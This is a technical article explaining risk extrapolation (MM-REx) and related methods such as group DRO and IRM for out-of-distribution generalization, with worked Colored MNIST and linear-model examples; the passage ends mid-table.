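# Risk extrapolation: training against losses extrapolated beyond the training environments

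## Training environments and overfitting to a few of them

Risk extrapolation is a family of training objectives for machine learning models that will be used in conditions unlike those in their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduced it. It requires training data from several identifiable sources, such as hospitals, cameras or simulators. A model has a loss (a number measuring how wrong its predictions are) on each source. Ordinary training lowers the average of these losses. Risk extrapolation also uses the differences between them, by allowing some sources a negative weight. The assumption is that whatever varies between the training sources may vary more when the model is used.

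Risk extrapolation addresses the problem of out-of-distribution generalization. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating new United Nations documents is an in-distribution problem, because the same process generated the training and test data, but translating requests typed by ordinary users is an out-of-distribution problem, because they use more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies. A self-driving car trained in a few cities and driven in many also faces an out-of-distribution problem. Arjovsky also points out that the problem can't be solved without assumptions, because the training data are no guide to test data that could be anything.

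### Environments and the worst case

An *environment* is one source of training or test data with its own distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Many papers say "domain" instead. The *environment loss* of a model $f$, which the papers call its "risk", is its expected loss on that source:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

A developer with data from $m$ training environments can estimate $m$ such losses. The losses that matter later belong to environments that supplied no data at all, labelled or unlabelled. The usual way to state the goal is therefore a low worst case over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible test environments:

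$$\min_f \max_{e\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(f).$$

The assumptions lie in the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with every experimental condition, observable or hypothetical, even one in which the Sun is switched off. It then narrows the set to changes that don't alter the label's expected value given its causes. A very broad set can include implausible distributions, and a model trained against those can become too pessimistic to be useful.

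### Two kinds of overfitting

A model overfits to its *examples* when its loss on them is much lower than its loss on new examples from the same environments. Training on more examples fixes this. A model overfits to its *environments* when it does well on new examples from those environments but badly elsewhere. More examples from the same environments help much less with this problem, because the regularity that fails elsewhere holds in the training environments and will also hold in a larger sample from them.

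*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained an animal classifier on images from fixed wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. It misclassified 19% of animal images at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. Adding more images from the same training locations helped less and less. Accuracy at the new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

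The same pattern appears across hospitals, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks pretrained on microscope images. Each network turns an image into a vector. For each image, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical centre. Neighbours shared the cancer type more often than the centre in only one of the ten networks, and the difference was slight. When a simple classifier built on these vectors made a mistake, the misleading neighbours came disproportionately from the same centre as the image. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of twenty such networks, in which none was fully robust. Robustness rose with the size of the training set in that comparison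 (a correlation of 0.69), though larger sets may also cover more centres.

An obvious remedy is to collect more environments rather than more examples, and this works in robotics. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned to pour water and place a computer mouse from human demonstrations in up to 32 training environments. Performance in unseen environments kept improving with the number of training environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. Using all of the demonstrations in each environment instead of half made almost no difference.

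Adding training environments helps less dependably elsewhere. Beery and colleagues saw little change in performance at new locations between two training cameras and ten, though they expected the gap to narrow with many more. For software agents that work with images as well as text, *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports a success rate in unseen environments that peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, although every environment contributed the same number of samples. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning of language-model agents raised success in the training domain and often lowered it in others. In medicine or ecology, the number of environments is often fixed, so researchers have to work with the few they have.

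### What changes between environments

A joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between environments. *Covariate shift* is a change in the input distribution $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. Moving to a clinic with older patients is an example, provided that the same scan indicates the same diagnosis at any age. *Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the correct prediction for the same input may differ between environments. Both shifts can occur together.

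The standard example is an image classifier that fails to recognize cows on a beach. Beery and colleagues submitted photographs to a commercial recognition service, which labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows have green backgrounds and most pictures of camels have sandy ones, so a network can reach a low training loss by classifying the background. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The background is then a *spurious feature*, an input feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, while the animal's shape is a stable feature.

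The same change between environments can be a concept shift for one feature and a covariate shift for the full input. The background's relation to the label changes between countries, but the whole picture's relation to the label does not, since a cow on a beach is a cow in every country and beach scenes are just rarer in some of them. In other problems, even the full input may relate to the label differently in another environment. An example is a problem where the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy, because the label was not determined from the image.

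We can see the 80% and the 90% only if we keep the two countries' pictures separate. Researchers commonly pool the data and shuffle them instead. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Shuffling makes a benchmark easier, but it removes the evidence of which regularities vary between environments.

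### Average loss and worst training loss

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training on the pooled data. With $n_e$ examples from environment $e$ and $n$ in total, it minimizes

$$R_{\text{ERM}}(f)=\sum_{e=1}^m \frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e(f),$$

where each $R_e$ is in practice an estimate from the sample. The environments' weights reflect how much data each happened to supply. A rare environment can have a terrible loss without moving the sum much.

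*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) replaces these fixed weights with the worst possible ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take $\mathcal{F}$ to be every mixture of the training environments, that is, every distribution obtained by drawing from environment $e$ with some probability $q_e$. Because an expectation is linear in the distribution, the loss on a mixture is the same mixture of the losses, and the objective is

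$$R_{\text{DRO}}(f)=\max_{q}\sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(f), \qquad q_e\ge 0,\quad \sum_e q_e=1.$$

The worst mixture is always a single environment:

$$\sum_e q_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\sum_e q_e \max_j R_j(f)\;=\;\max_j R_j(f),$$

$$\text{with equality when } q_e=1 \text{ for an environment with the largest loss.}$$

The first line requires non-negative weights. Group DRO is then equivalent to minimizing the largest training loss, and it protects only against interpolations between the training environments. In the two-country example, every mixture has between 80% and 90% of its cows on pasture, so the protection doesn't extend to a country with 10%.

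How much this limits the method depends on how the developer divides the data into environments. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, but they form a group, so the mixtures include one made up entirely of them. A developer who already knows the spurious feature and has at least a few counterexamples can therefore bring the dangerous case within the range of interpolation. When the environments are hospitals or countries, nobody has sorted the data by the spurious feature.

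Sagawa and colleagues warn that a network large enough to fit every training example has almost no loss in any environment. The average and maximum losses are then both near zero, and group DRO has no high-loss environment to improve. It needs regularization (a constraint that keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly) to differ from ERM.

A linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how interpolation fails even with unlimited data. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

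$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1,$$

where $X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares predictor puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With two training environments at $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the best predictor for any mixture has a weight on $X_2$ between 0.91 and 0.95. ERM and group DRO both end in that interval, because a minimizer of the worst training loss also minimizes some non-negatively weighted sum of the losses. If a test environment then sets $X_2$ to a million, the error is enormous. The rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has a higher loss in both training environments, and no change to $X_2$ can affect it.

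### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed as a way to find rules like $\hat Y = X_1$, is the method that most papers on risk extrapolation use for comparison. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$ on top of those features, and requires that one and the same $w$ be optimal in every training environment:

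$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

A representation that passes on the background of the cow pictures violates the constraint, since the best use of the background differs between the 80% country and the 90% country. Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the exact form impractical for neural networks. The practical form, IRMv1, fixes the predictor at the number 1 and adds a penalty on a gradient:

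$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ changes with $w$, a factor that multiplies all of the model's outputs. If the gradient is zero in every environment, a slight rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them, and IRMv1 uses this condition as its test for invariance. The constant $\gamma\ge 0$ sets how heavily violations are penalized.

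### Colored MNIST

Much of the argument about these methods runs through one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
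4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit is the stable feature. A rule that reads it perfectly still errs on a quarter of the images in any environment, because of the flips in step 2. Colour is the spurious feature: more accurate than shape in both training environments, and nearly always wrong at test. The error rates follow directly from the construction, taking the training environments as equal in size:

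| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Training average | Worst in training | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predict from colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Colour has a lower average training error, the criterion of ERM, than shape (0.15 against 0.25). Its worst training error, the criterion of group DRO, is also lower (0.20 against 0.25). Using both features is no more accurate than using colour alone. In the first environment, colour is right and shape wrong with probability $0.8\times0.25=0.20$, and the reverse holds with probability $0.2\times0.75=0.15$, so it is better to follow colour when they disagree. In the second environment, these probabilities are 0.225 and 0.075. Following colour is therefore the most accurate rule in each training environment, and no non-negative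 weighting of the two error rates can favour another.

Neural networks train on a smoother loss than the error rate, usually cross-entropy, which also depends on the confidence of a prediction. The predictor that minimises the highest cross-entropy across the training environments is optimal for the first environment. It adds up evidence from both features, $\ln 4\approx1.39$ for colour and $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for shape, so it still follows colour whenever the two conflict. Every mixture of the training environments has a colour error between 0.10 and 0.20, far below the test environment's 0.90.

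## Extrapolated losses: giving environments negative weight

No non-negative weighting of the two training errors in Colored MNIST favours the shape rule over the colour rule. *Minimax risk extrapolation* (MM-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced, therefore allows negative weights. The weights must still sum to one, but a constant $\lambda_{\min}$ replaces the lower bound of zero:

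$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\max_{\lambda}\sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_e R_e(f),\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e=1,\quad \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}.$$

An *extrapolated loss* is a weighted sum of this kind with at least one negative weight, and $\lambda_{\min}$ sets the *extrapolation strength*. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ the objective is group DRO. At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ every weight equals $1/m$, so the objective is the plain average of the losses (the same as ERM if the environments are equal in size). Making $\lambda_{\min}$ more negative widens the set of allowed weightings. The paper confusingly describes "larger" values of $\lambda_{\min}$ as widening this set, when it means more negative ones. An earlier version wrote the bound as $-\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ does widen the set.

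### The closed form

Training doesn't have to search through the weightings. Suppose we first give every environment the minimum weight $\lambda_{\min}$. That leaves $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute, and the sum is largest if all of it goes to the environment with the largest loss. In symbols, write $\lambda_e=\lambda_{\min}+\mu_e$ with $\mu_e\ge 0$ and $\sum_e\mu_e=1-m\lambda_{\min}$. Then

$$\sum_e\lambda_eR_e=\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e+\sum_e\mu_eR_e\;\le\;\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e+(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e,$$

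with equality when the whole surplus is on the largest loss. The closed form is therefore

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e(f).$$

Take three environments with losses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $\lambda_{\min}=-1$. The worst weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is $-0.2-0.3+1.5=1.0$. Group DRO gives 0.5 for the same model. For a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ we can also rearrange the closed form to

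$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\max_eR_e(f)+|\lambda_{\min}|\sum_e\Big(\max_jR_j(f)-R_e(f)\Big),$$

which is the largest loss plus a charge for every environment that does better than the worst one. The effect on the ranking of models is drastic:

| Losses in the three environments | Average | Group DRO | MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
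| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Group DRO scores the first three models equally. MM-REx ranks them in the reverse order of their average loss, and it even ranks the last model, which is bad everywhere, above the first. MM-REx still favors low losses to some extent, because its weights sum to one and so lowering every loss by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that during training the losses typically become so close that the worst environment changes from one step to the next, and that the average then falls gradually. These abrupt switches are one reason the paper's experiments concentrate on a smoother objective that penalizes the variance of the losses.

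The same $\lambda_{\min}$ also has a stronger effect when there are more environments. The worst environment gets weight $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$, which at $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ is 3 with three environments and 10 with ten.

The closed form makes MM-REx quick to compute, but it also raises a doubt about what the objective means. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) points out that the objective is a fixed combination of the average and the worst loss, and that the maximum is always at one of $m$ weightings. Rosenfeld et al. see little in it that captures why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation. To connect the objective with test environments, we need to know which distributions the weighted losses correspond to.

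### From weighted losses to weighted distributions

For a model $f$ and discrete data, we can rearrange the weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=\sum_e\lambda_e\sum_{x,y}P_e(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}\Big[\sum_e\lambda_eP_e(x,y)\Big]\ell(f(x),y).$$

The weighted sum of the losses is therefore the loss on the same weighted sum of the distributions. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums over data values. The identity requires the same model and loss function in every environment, but the weights can be negative. The loss can also be nonlinear in the model's parameters, so the identity holds for neural networks as well as regressions.

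Suppose the two countries in the cow picture example have 80% and 90% of their cows on pasture and are otherwise identical. Twice the second distribution minus the first gives a country with 100% of its cows on pasture. Eight times the first minus seven times the second gives the country with 10%.

This procedure extrapolates the frequency of pictures and doesn't blend the pictures themselves. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider such blending unlikely to be meaningful for data as complex as images.

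### Colored MNIST by hand

The three Colored MNIST environments differ only in the probability $p$ that the colour contradicts the label (0.2 and 0.1 in training, 0.9 at test). Every joint probability of an image and a label contains either $p$ or $1-p$ as a factor, so a weighted sum of the environments is the environment with the same weighted sum of their values of $p$. Since $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$,

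$$P_{\text{test}}=8\,P_{\text{first}}-7\,P_{\text{second}}$$

holds exactly, for the whole distribution.

Measured by 0-1 error (the share of wrong predictions), the colour rule has losses of 0.20 and 0.10 and the shape rule has 0.25 twice. The closed form gives

$$\text{colour: }(1-2\lambda_{\min})\,0.20+\lambda_{\min}\,0.30=0.20-0.10\,\lambda_{\min},\qquad \text{shape: }0.25.$$

The shape rule therefore wins once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

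| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Values of $p$ in the set | Objective for colour rule | Objective for shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −3 | −0.20 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −7 | −0.60 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The threshold is at −0.5 because the set then reaches $p=0.25$, where colour is exactly as unreliable as shape. To find the shape rule, MM-REx only has to reach distributions where colour, the spurious feature, is less reliable than shape, and these can be far from the test environment.

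With cross-entropy, the change is gradual. Between $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$ and $-3$, the best predictor follows shape when the two features conflict, but still uses colour to adjust its confidence. At $-3$ the set reaches $p=0.5$, where colour carries no information. The best predictor there ignores colour, and its loss is the same for every $p$, so no predictor has a lower worst-case loss. Making $\lambda_{\min}$ more negative than $-3$ doesn't change the optimum.

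This calculation assumes that the model can already read the shape perfectly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* trained networks that had to learn to read it. They reached 66.1% accuracy in the test environment with MM-REx, compared with 22.3% when minimizing the worst loss over mixtures and 17.1% with ERM. A perfect shape reader would score 75%. The paper reused settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen with access to the test environment, so the result is not evidence that a developer without test data would find a suitable strength.

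### Negative probabilities

At $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ the table contains colour error rates down to −0.60, which no dataset can have. Because the bound is the same for both environments, allowing the weights 8 and −7, which produce the test environment, also allows −7 and 8. These give probability −0.6 to colours that contradict the label and 1.6 to colours that agree with it. The result is a *signed measure*. Its values sum to one, as those of a distribution do, but some are negative.

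For two environments $A$ and $B$ we can work out when this starts. The extreme weighting $(1-\lambda_{\min})P_A+\lambda_{\min}P_B$ stays non-negative only if, for every outcome,

$$\frac{P_B(x,y)}{P_A(x,y)}\;\le\;1+\frac{1}{|\lambda_{\min}|}.$$

At $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the extrapolated distributions are all valid only if no outcome is more than twice as common in one training environment as in the other. Colored MNIST is exactly at that limit, since a misleading colour has probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.1 in the other. With any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −1, some of the extrapolated distributions would have negative probabilities.

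*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reinterprets a negative probability of an example as a positive probability of the same example with its loss negated, so training rewards the model for getting the example wrong. With two classes and 0-1 error, this is equivalent, up to a constant, to training on the example with the opposite label. A negative probability can therefore represent a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that no training environment contains. Unlike 0-1 error, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so its negation could decrease forever. MM-REx prevents this by taking the maximum over the permitted weights. Equal weights are always permitted, so the objective can't fall below the average loss.

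Negative weights can also give a model a higher loss on the extrapolated distribution even though its loss is lower on every example, and taking the maximum doesn't prevent this. It can happen only when the extrapolated distribution has negative probabilities. Suppose that 60% of patients at one clinic and 70% at another are over 65, and that the clinics differ in nothing else. At $\lambda_{\min}=-4$ the extreme weighting has 110% older patients and −10% younger ones. A model with an error of 0.3 on older patients and 0.1 on younger ones has losses of 0.22 and 0.24 at the two clinics, and an MM-REx objective of 0.32. A model with an error of 0.3 on everybody has an objective of 0.30, so MM-REx ranks it higher, although it is worse for younger patients and no better for older ones. In this example, the reversal occurs only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-3$, where the share of older patients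 exceeds 100%.

Negative weights can also destroy convexity. A convex function has no local minimum above its global one, which makes it comparatively easy to minimize, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct two convex losses in one parameter for which subtraction breaks this. For $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ and a parameter $\theta$ they are

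$$R_1=\theta^2,\qquad R_2=\theta^4+\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad 2R_1-R_2=\tfrac32\theta^2-\theta^4.$$

The extrapolated loss on the right falls without limit as $\theta$ grows. Taking the maximum of this loss and the one with the opposite weighting, $2R_2-R_1=2\theta^4$, gives an objective that is bounded below but still isn't convex for $\theta$ between 0.5 and about 0.7. Losing convexity is a drawback for linear models, whose training problems are often convex, but neural network training is non-convex anyway.

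### The argument for extrapolating

In the published version of the paper, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, state two assumptions: variation across the training environments is representative of the variation at test time, and the shifts at test time may be more extreme. Getting from these to MM-REx takes two further premises, so the full argument has four:

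1. Test environments differ from the training environments along the same directions in which the training environments differ from each other.
2. They may lie further along those directions.
3. The extrapolated distributions stand for data that the model could meet.
4. The right model is the one with the lowest worst-case loss over those distributions.

If all of these assumptions hold, minimizing the worst extrapolated loss brings training closer to plausible test conditions than group DRO does. Colored MNIST satisfies the first two by construction, but real data are rarely guaranteed to.

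### The directions that training environments supply

We can write any weighted sum of $m$ distributions, with weights that sum to one, as

$$P_1+\sum_{e=2}^m\lambda_e\,(P_e-P_1),$$

so $m$ environments supply at most $m-1$ directions of change. Two hospitals supply one, and it bundles all their differences in a fixed proportion. If the second hospital has both older patients and a newer scanner, extrapolation moves age and scanner together. A third hospital with older patients and the old scanner isn't on the line.

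An outcome that has zero probability in every training environment also has zero probability in every weighted sum of them. Suppose one laboratory stains its slides lightly and another darkly. No weighting of these two environments can produce the slides of a third laboratory that stains still more darkly, even though it seems to continue the trend, because those slides appear in neither environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention that, with a model of how the data arise, one could work with the parameters of that model instead. In the laboratory example, this could mean extrapolating the darkness of the stain. In Colored MNIST the two kinds of extrapolation coincide, because the parameter that varies is itself a probability.

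Taken literally, then, the premise is false for most changes of camera, hospital or scanner. A weaker version is more plausible. MM-REx needs only the losses to extrapolate, so it is enough that

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)=\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)$$

holds for the models that training might choose. A meadow at a new camera site differs from every meadow in the training images, but a classifier may respond to it just as it responds to the others. If the classifier's output depends only on the animal's shape and the presence of grass, only the joint frequencies of those two features and the label matter, and these can lie on the line. Whether a network will treat unfamiliar grass as grass is a question about its learned features, and the training losses can't settle it. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* has the stronger version as its condition. This *Accounting for Unobserved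 Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) method, which has its own extrapolation strength, carries its guarantee over to new environments as long as their distributions are weighted sums of the training distributions.

### Outside the convex hull

The *convex hull* of a set of points contains all their mixtures, so group DRO covers the convex hull of the training environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues from geometry that test environments are likely to fall outside this hull. In a space with many dimensions, most of an object's volume lies near its boundary, so a new point usually falls outside the hull of the points already seen, even if all of them come from the same source. The paper argues that environments also vary in many attributes, and that in medicine one could even treat each patient as an environment.

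A small calculation supports the conclusion. Suppose environments are random draws whose attributes vary continuously and independently. The chance that a new environment falls within the range of $m$ earlier ones on a single attribute is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 82% with ten training environments. The chance that it falls within the range on all of ten attributes is only 13%. The chance that it falls within the hull is lower still, because the hull is smaller than the box these ranges form.

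Researchers who study images, where the points are single examples rather than environments, agree that new examples usually lie outside the hull of the training examples, but disagree about how much this matters. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the hull unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies outside the hull of the training images, though not far outside. But *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) reports that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test examples lie inside the hull. Closeness to the training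 examples also predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, so being outside the hull is a poor measure of difficulty.

The geometric argument also counts against MM-REx. Weights that sum to one but may be negative reach only the *affine hull*, the flat surface through the training points, which is a line for two environments and a plane for three. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more dimensions than points, a new point almost surely lies outside the entire subspace they occupy. If environments vary in a hundred independent ways, a fourth one will lie outside the plane through the first three, and no negative weights will reach it. High dimension is therefore as good a reason to doubt that the training environments supply the right directions as it is to doubt group DRO. The case for MM-REx is strongest when a few attributes account for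 most of the variation and the training environments cover only a narrow part of those attributes' range.

Collecting more varied environments makes the second premise matter less. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) observes that greater diversity makes an unseen distribution more likely to fall inside the hull, where mixtures already cover it.

Even where test environments do lie further out, we can't infer from the premise how far. How far a given $\lambda_{\min}$ extrapolates also depends on how much the training environments differ. If the colour error rates in training had been 0.20 and 0.19, reaching 0.90 would have taken $\lambda_{\min}=-70$ instead of −7. Large weights also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 images per environment, the colour rule's error in the first training environment has a standard error of about 0.013, while the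 extrapolated error, with weights of 8 and −7, has a standard error of about 0.12.

### Whether the extrapolated data could exist

Under the ratio condition for negative probabilities, every extrapolated distribution over raw images from fixed cameras is impossible. Two fixed cameras never produce the same image, so every image is infinitely more common in one environment than in the other. Any negative weight on a camera therefore gives negative probability to all its images.

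The defence is again to look at features instead of pixels. The two countries' cow pictures have no image in common, but both sets include cows on pasture and cows elsewhere, and their frequencies can be extrapolated a long way before any turns negative. A weight of 9 on the 80% country and −8 on the 90% country still gives a possible country, one with no cows on pasture. So the third premise can hold for a coarse description of the data even when it fails for the data themselves. But training applies the weights to everything the model has learned, including features that only one environment contains. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the question by treating MM-REx as a reweighting of losses, which is mathematically sound but gives up the claim that the worst case represents data anyone could collect.

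### Planning for the worst case

Even if the extrapolated distributions are all possible, minimizing the worst loss over them is a choice, and it can raise the average error. On Colored MNIST, using the shape rule instead of the colour rule raises the average training error from 0.15 to 0.25. The shape rule's error would also be ten percentage points higher in future environments that resemble the training environments, but 65 points lower in ones that resemble the test environment, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. The two rules have the same expected error when the chance of a reversed environment is about 13%, so a developer who thinks reversal is less likely than that, and who cares about average performance, should keep the colour rule.

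Rosenfeld and colleagues object to worst-case training in general. They argue that test environments in nature aren't chosen to hurt a particular model, and that such training is often needlessly conservative, though they accept it for safety-critical uses. As an alternative, they study a repeated game. In each round, a learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a weighting of the environments, and the learner incurs the resulting loss and may then retrain. They measure success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

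When the adversary can use only mixtures, regret over $T$ rounds must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$, and ERM on the environments seen so far achieves this rate. If the adversary can also use negative weights and react to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. If the adversary must fix all the weightings in advance, shrinking the average is possible but NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm can do it in general. Regret then grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, and ERM with random noise added to its objective matches that rate if it can solve the non-convex problems involved. By this measure, no method improves on the growth rate of ERM or its noisy variant, whether or not the adversary extrapolates.

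The result weakens the case for MM-REx when a developer can retrain after every new environment and early mistakes are tolerable. It is less relevant to a diagnostic model that a hospital installs once and can't easily retrain. For that model, what matters is the loss in the first unfamiliar environment, which long-run regret doesn't measure.

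## Linear models in which an extrapolated loss is an exact worst case

In a linear model with squared loss, an extrapolated loss can be exactly the worst loss over a set of real environments. This holds when one training environment is undisturbed and the other adds a random shift to some of the variables. The set then contains every environment whose shift stays below a chosen size. Usually, nobody can prove that an extrapolated loss is the loss on data that one could collect.

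### The worst loss over larger shifts

Suppose that every variable is a linear function of the other variables plus noise with mean zero, and that these functions and the noise are the same in every environment. Environments differ only in a random vector $S$, the shift, which they add to the noise vector $N$ and which is uncorrelated with it. The error of a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$ is then linear in the noise and the shift:

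$$Y-\beta^\top X=u_\beta^\top(N+S).$$

The vector $u_\beta$ depends on the predictor but not on the environment. When we square this error and take the average, the cross term between noise and shift disappears. Writing $R_O$ for the loss in the undisturbed environment, we get

$$R_S(\beta)=R_O(\beta)+u_\beta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[SS^\top]\,u_\beta.$$

The shift therefore affects the loss only through its second moments (its average squares and products). Let $A$ be the shift in the second training environment and $R_A$ the loss there. Then $R_A-R_O=u_\beta^\top\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]u_\beta$, which is never negative.

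Now consider every test shift with at most $\gamma$ times the observed second moment in every direction. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the penalty constant of IRMv1.) For such a shift,

$$R_S(\beta)\;\le\;R_O(\beta)+\gamma\big(R_A(\beta)-R_O(\beta)\big)=(1-\gamma)R_O(\beta)+\gamma R_A(\beta),$$

$$\text{with equality for } S=\sqrt{\gamma}\,A.$$

For $\gamma>1$ the undisturbed environment has a negative weight, so the right-hand side is an extrapolated loss. The worst test environment scales the training shift up by $\sqrt\gamma$ and has exactly this loss. Risk extrapolation is meant for this situation, where the test shift is a larger version of the training shift. The right-hand side is also the MM-REx objective for two environments with $\lambda_{\min}=1-\gamma$, because the shifted environment never has the lower loss. It is the group DRO objective at $\gamma=1$ and the plain average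 at $\gamma=1/2$.

*Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022) proves this formula for a model in which shifts act on the inputs but never directly on the label. The inequality also holds without this restriction. The restriction is there so that the causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the label, has the same loss under every shift.

The objective is also convex in $\beta$, since it adds a non-negative multiple of one convex quadratic to another. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that negative weights can make an objective non-convex, but that can't happen here.

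### The cost and reach of partial extrapolation

Take one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$ of the label, where only the effect shifts:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2+S.$$

All three noises are independent with variance 1. The shift is zero in the first training environment, and has mean zero and variance 1 in the second. A predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the error

$$Y-aX_1-bX_2=(1-a-b)N_1+(1-b)N_Y-b(N_2+S),$$

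so $a=1-b$ is the best choice under any shift. If the shift has second moment $s$, the loss is then

$$R=(1-b)^2+b^2(1+s).$$

Extrapolating to $\gamma$ means minimizing this at $s=\gamma$, which gives $b=1/(2+\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ grows from 0, the weight on $X_2$ falls from 1/2 towards zero, its value in the causal predictor $\hat Y=X_1$.

| Predictor | Weight on $X_2$ | Loss at $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=8$ | $s=100$ |
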